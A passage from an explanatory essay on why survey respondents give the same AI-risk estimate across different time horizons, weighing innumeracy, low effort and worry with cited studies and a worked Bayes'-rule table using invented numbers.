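The explanations in the table can apply together. The psychologist Ellen Peters and her colleagues argued in 2006 that irrelevant feelings influence less numerate people more, whereas highly numerate people tend to draw clearer feelings from the numbers. A respondent who can't work out how a risk builds up over a century may answer from their feeling about AI instead. Innumeracy then explains why the answer doesn't rise for longer periods, and worry explains why it is 20% rather than 2%.

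This makes numeracy a poor way to separate the two explanations. If numerate people give less flat answers, that may be because they can do the arithmetic or because they don't need to fall back on a feeling. Giving respondents a calculator that converts an annual risk into the risk over any period wouldn't settle it either. A frightened respondent could enter 1% a year because it felt right, and the calculator would return about 10% for a decade and 63% for a century. Those answers would no longer be flat, even though they still came from a feeling.

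Low effort and worry can combine in the same way. Suppose 100 people give flat estimates without much thought, and 40 of them are reporting how they feel about AI. Low effort then helps explain all 100 estimates, and worry helps explain up to 40.

Strong feelings may even reduce effort. Philips, Pachur and colleagues note in *Does Time Pressure Alter the Affect Gap in Risky Choice?* that people choose faster and look at less information when side effects are at stake than when money is. If worry about AI also makes people answer quickly, comparing only respondents who spent equal time on the question will hide part of worry's effect.

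Philips and colleagues tested whether strong feelings flatten choices by using up mental capacity. They gave 153 Belgian students problems like the ones in Basel and told about half to choose as fast as possible. If feelings worked this way, hurrying should have widened the gap between medical and monetary choices. It didn't, and on some measures the gap was slightly narrower. This suggests that feelings make people neglect probabilities in some other way, so worry shouldn't simply be counted as another form of low effort. However, the students were choosing between drugs with stated probabilities, and hurrying could have a different effect on people who have to produce an estimate.

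### How much a flat answer should change one's mind

Bayes' rule shows how strongly a flat answer supports the affect reading. Let "feeling" mean that the respondent's number comes from a feeling, and "no feeling" that it comes from anything else, even if the respondent happens to be worried. Then

odds of feeling after a flat answer = odds before × P(flat | feeling) / P(flat | no feeling)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of people who report a feeling give flat answers. If 10% of the others also do, a flat answer multiplies the odds that someone reports a feeling by 9. If 60% of the others do, it multiplies those odds by only 1.5. The table shows the resulting probability for three starting probabilities.

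| Share of flat answers without a feeling | Starting from 20% | Starting from 50% | Starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 90% | 97% |
| 30% | 43% | 75% | 92% |
| 60% | 27% | 60% | 86% |
| 90% | 20% | 50% | 80% |

When flat answers are common among people who report no feeling, readers don't learn much from a flat answer, and their conclusion depends mostly on what they already believed. In the third row, a reader who already believed that AI estimates express worry ends up at 86% after seeing the same answer that leaves a sceptic at 27%.

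Asking more questions may help little, because one person's flat answers can all have the same cause. The person might copy one number down the page, report an undated p(doom) every time, or never notice that the deadlines differed. In each case, flat answers after the first may add almost nothing. By contrast, if ten flat answers each multiplied the odds by 1.5 independently of the others, together they would multiply the odds by about 58 and raise an even chance to 98%.

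It works better to rule out the rival explanations one at a time. Suppose a respondent can repeat the deadline afterwards, took several minutes, uses decimals elsewhere in the survey and passes a test on how risks accumulate. Among such respondents, perhaps only 20% of those who aren't reporting a feeling would still give a flat answer. Starting from even odds that a respondent is reporting a feeling, a flat answer would then raise the probability to 82%. The remaining rival explanation would be a considered belief that the danger comes early or not at all, and researchers could ask the respondent about that.

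A flat answer still favours the affect reading, if only slightly, in all of these examples except the one where 90% of both groups answer flatly. Common alternatives weaken the inference without showing that worry plays no part. Flatness would count against worry only if it were less common among people who report a feeling than among the rest. This is plausible, because fear grows as a threat gets closer and could tilt answers instead of flattening them. If half of the people who report a feeling answer flatly and 60% of the others do, a flat answer lowers the probability of a feeling from 50% to 45%.
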